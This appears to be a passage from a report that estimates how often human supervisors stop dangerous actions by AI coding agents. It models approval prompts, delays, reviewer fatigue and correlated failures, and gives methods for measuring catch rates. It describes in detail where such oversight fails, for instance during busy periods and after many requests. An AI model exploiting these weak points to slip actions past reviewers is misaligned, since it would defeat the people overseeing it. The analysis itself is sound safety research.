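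Training people to recognise dangerous commands would achieve little if those commands take effect in nine seconds. Once there is a 60-second delay, giving someone already at the screen more time raises the share of dangerous actions stopped by only about one percentage point. A much longer delay helps because an absent person may come back. If a two-day delay made it 95 per cent likely that somebody looks, people would stop about 32 per cent of dangerous actions, almost as many as with an agent that waits.

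The 36 per cent estimate for the waiting agent also assumes that the prompts are on. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with them off. If dangerous actions were as common in those sessions as in the others, the estimate would fall to 27 per cent.

### When the time available varies

As with drivers, a typical response time does not show how slow the slowest responses are. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a paper on nuclear plants, warns that a single figure can hide the risk from differences between crews and between plant conditions.

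The time available varies as well. One deletion might finish in five seconds and another in five minutes, depending on how much there is to delete. If the time budget is also lognormal, with a median of a and the same spread as the response times, the share of responses that arrive in time is:

Φ((ln a − ln 20) / √(0.8² + 0.8²))

With a median budget of 60 seconds, this gives an 83 per cent chance of stopping the agent in time, instead of 92. With a median budget of nine seconds, it gives 24 per cent instead of 16, because a few of the deletions are slow enough for someone to catch. Variation in the time budget therefore lowers the chance if a design usually allows enough time and raises it if the design usually does not. Anyone who uses a single time budget in a safety case should say whether it is typical or the shortest likely to occur.

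### Why separate measurements cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact chance when each one is conditional on the earlier steps. People rarely have such figures. They are more likely to take the chance that someone is present from a log, catch rates from a published test and response times from another experiment, then multiply them as if the steps were independent.

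Speed and good judgement are probably linked. Someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds lowers the average response time but stops nothing, while someone who recognises the danger may have opened a file first. The relevant response time is therefore that of people who decide correctly. If their median is 40 seconds instead of 20, the nine-second design stops about 0.5 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 3, and the 60-second delay stops about 12 per cent instead of 16.

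Presence and judgement can also rise and fall together, in which case treating them as independent makes the estimate too low. Suppose a supervisor spends half the time on quiet work, with a 90 per cent chance of being present and a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly. During the busy half, both chances are 10 per cent. The averages are 50 and 40 per cent, as in the first calculation, but with the 60-second delay the supervisor now stops about 25 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 16 per cent, because good judgement mostly coincides with presence.

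That advantage disappears if danger comes mainly in busy periods. In this example, the chance of a successful stop during busy work is below 1 per cent. If 80 per cent of the dangerous actions happened then, the overall figure would be about 10 per cent. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, expect this pattern on submarines, where the sailor who watches for network intrusions also helps to operate the combat systems. An intrusion would do the most damage in shallow or crowded waters, where that sailor also has the most other work. An engineer repairing a failed website with an agent's help could easily be in the same position. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet tested whether such conditions make people worse at reviewing alerts.

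Adding a second reviewer raises the same difficulty. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately verify an identification made by certain remote biometric systems, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25 per cent. If both missed the same commands, the rate would stay at 13.6 per cent. The actual rate is probably between these two figures, and measuring it requires a test with both reviewers.

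The NRC advises nuclear analysts to check whether two human failures are independent, completely dependent or something in between. If the failures are partly dependent, analysts adjust the probability of the second to account for how the first changed the situation. Without measurements of how often both failures happen together, an analyst of AI agents could at least give the result under both independence and complete dependence.

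### When requests exceed a reviewer's capacity

A reviewer's judgement may also get worse as requests accumulate, so sending more actions for approval can make each review less reliable. Turan simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and labelled 83 of them dangerous in the broad sense that someone should approve or block them. Many of the others were hard cases too, chosen because they looked more dangerous than they were.

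An automated guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It let low-scoring actions proceed and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depended on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and on a capacity C:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, to 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent at the 65th, and stays at 20 per cent after that. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find what share of actions should go to the reviewer to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

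| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions (64 per cent) is better than sending all of them. The guard wrongly lets some dangerous actions proceed, but the reviewer is less tired when the other dangerous ones arrive.

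Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The formula alone nearly reproduces the simulated result for sending every action to the reviewer. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 52 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent in the simulation. The difference presumably comes from where the dangerous actions fell.

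However, reviewer fatigue makes sending fewer requests safer only if the guard is good at removing harmless ones. If the guard chose 80 actions at random, the evenly spread sequence would let about 59 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 52 per cent if it sent everything. This is because even a tired reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that the guard lets proceed is never caught. An organisation that cuts its approval requests therefore needs to show that the requests it removes were mostly safe.

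The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. If every reliability in Turan's model were multiplied by 0.17, then with a capacity of 25, sending 64 per cent of the actions would catch about 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, and sending everything would catch about 7 per cent. The best share to send would be the same, but the gain over sending everything would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 3. When reviewers are this unreliable from the start, improving what they see probably matters more than finding the ideal number of requests.

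An analyst can include load in the probability chain by making the value for "judged rightly" depend on the number of earlier requests. Based on Anthropic's test results, a person supervising the waiting agent would stop about 15 per cent of dangerous actions early in a session, but only 4 or 5 per cent after 50 prompts. The overall figure of 13.6 per cent depends on when the dangerous commands appeared in the test, so it would be too high for a team whose sessions are mostly longer.

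A slower decline may also occur over many sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and divided each person's reviews into ten consecutive stages. Between the first stage and the last, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Approval also rose when reviewers were compared with their own earlier decisions, so the departure of stricter reviewers alone does not explain the increase. But the agents' code may have improved, and a rising approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers missed more faults. If they did, a break or a new day would not fully restore their catch rate, and Turan's curve, which depends on a simple count of requests, would be too optimistic.

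### What carries over from cars, hospitals and control rooms

Researchers have studied drivers, nurses and plant operators for much longer than people who supervise agents. The general patterns in those studies apply to agent supervision better than the specific numbers do.

Response times should have a long tail for users of agents, as they do when drivers take over, when nurses answer alarms and even when people are only asked to press a button. Users of agents may be slower still because they can leave the desk. In the earlier driving example, one response in 20 took more than about twice the median time. The assumption used here raises that threshold to almost four times the median, and it could easily be higher for real users.

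The effects of workload should carry over to supervising agents too, although their cause may differ. A person can check only so many items in an hour, whether they are refinery alarms or an agent's commands. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts per day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. Findings about fatigue and distrust are harder to apply to agents. The larger hospital study in Philadelphia found no link between recent unnecessary alarms and slower responses after adjusting for other factors, so nobody should assume a particular fatigue curve for people supervising agents without measuring it.

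In several of these settings, people also detect fewer signals when signals are scarce, and many ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. Dangerous requests from agents are probably rarer than the events in those experiments, which is a reason to distrust catch rates from tests where dangerous requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, half the requests were malicious, and the paper notes that real work will not have such an even split. Its results are still useful for comparing screens. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence. Turning that evidence into a statement of the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, though by a very uncertain amount, and made decisions faster.

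Reaction times measured in seconds do not apply to people supervising agents. Drivers take over in about 2.7 seconds on average because they know the controls and can often see the hazard as soon as they look up. Someone supervising an agent has to read the command and may need to check another file to understand it. In one of the Magentic-UI experiments, people who found an error with the help of a new display took 230 seconds on average. If response times averaged 230 seconds, with the spread and the other inputs unchanged, a 60-second delay would let people stop only about 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

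Supervisors of AI agents also lack physical cues. A driver can feel the car drift, and a nurse can see that a child is struggling to breathe. An agent deleting the wrong folder produces the same kind of text as one deleting the right folder, so the supervisor relies much more on what the software displays. Screens can also change too quickly to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites containing deceptive designs. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions as a result.

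Finally, much of the older evidence comes from trained staff. An earlier nuclear method from the NRC assumes control-room crews who have trained to work together, with defined roles and procedures. Its error rates are for such crews responding to disturbances they have prepared for. Anyone with a subscription can supervise a coding agent, and they usually do so alone, with no procedure to follow when it goes wrong. The method is a good model for organising the calculation, but applying its probabilities to these users would be indefensible.

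### Measuring the inputs

An organisation can replace the assumed values with its own. Four of the five inputs come from fairly simple tests and logs.

| Input | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Run known dangerous actions on copies of files and count how many trigger a prompt or warning | Testing only actions that the detector was built to recognise |
| Present | Check at random moments whether anyone is watching | Counting everyone who is logged in |
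| In time | Time responses from the signal, and measure how soon each kind of harm is complete | Leaving out people who never respond |
| Stop works | Press the stop during tasks of realistic size and wait until the last action ends | Stopping the clock when the screen says "stopped" |

The organisation should report response times as percentiles, such as the 50th, 90th and 95th, along with the share of people who exceeded the time budget or never responded. As in the driving studies, a trial with about 20 people is too small to support a claim about the slowest responses.

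Judgement takes more effort to measure because it requires planting tests in normal work. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt is a safe way to plant a request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying near misses from the organisation's own records. Reviewers with plenty of time first decide the right answer, and the organisation then checks how often people catch the same problems under their usual workload. If unhurried reviewers also miss a problem, a lighter workload will not fix it. The more likely cause is the screen or the reviewers' knowledge.

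People disagree about whether some requests are safe. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, and it called 87 safe in the pragmatic role but 45 in the cautious role. Human reviewers might agree more or less often. The creator of the online game had the same problem with a command that read a settings file, which is harmless unless the file contains passwords or keys. The catch rate should therefore be measured on planted requests that several experts independently judged dangerous, and results for disputed requests should be reported separately.

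The organisation should also record how many requests each person had already answered. Detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's test, from 17 to 5 per cent, takes roughly 100 planted requests early in sessions and 100 late. A team of 20 people who each received one planted request a week would need about ten weeks. To avoid comparing different kinds of people, the organisation should choose the moment for each planted request at random in advance, and report how many sessions ended before that moment.

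If the approval screen summarizes what an action will do, some of the planted summaries should be wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes this as a next study, because a confident but mistaken summary could persuade people to approve something they would otherwise question.

The same report should give the rate of needless stops, since these can cancel the benefit of supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, supervision made people less likely to fall for deceptive designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but largely because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected. A test should therefore include harmless requests that look alarming. Turan's collection has 12, such as one to delete a folder of downloaded code packages that the user can reinstall.

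The last thing to report is sampling error. For a large test, the 95 per cent range around a measured catch rate p from n planted requests is about:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Anthropic's 143 catches out of 1,053 give a plausible range of roughly 11.5 to 15.7 per cent for the catch rate. If the 0.9 for flagging were exactly right, the waiting agent would stop between 10 and 14 per cent of dangerous actions. A team that caught 3 of 20 planted requests would have a similar catch rate, 15 per cent, but a plausible range of about 5 to 36 per cent (calculated with Wilson's method, which works better for small samples). Even if people catch all 30 of 30 planted requests, they could still be missing almost 10 per cent of such requests in the long run.

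These ranges assume that the results of the planted requests are independent. Giving 200 requests to the same five people provides less evidence about a workforce than giving one request to each of 200 people, because one careless person can account for many of the misses. The ranges also cover only random variation, not the difference between a vendor's paid testers and a company's own engineers. In the tests described here, the catch rate changed from about 14 per cent to about 67 per cent when the people and the task changed.
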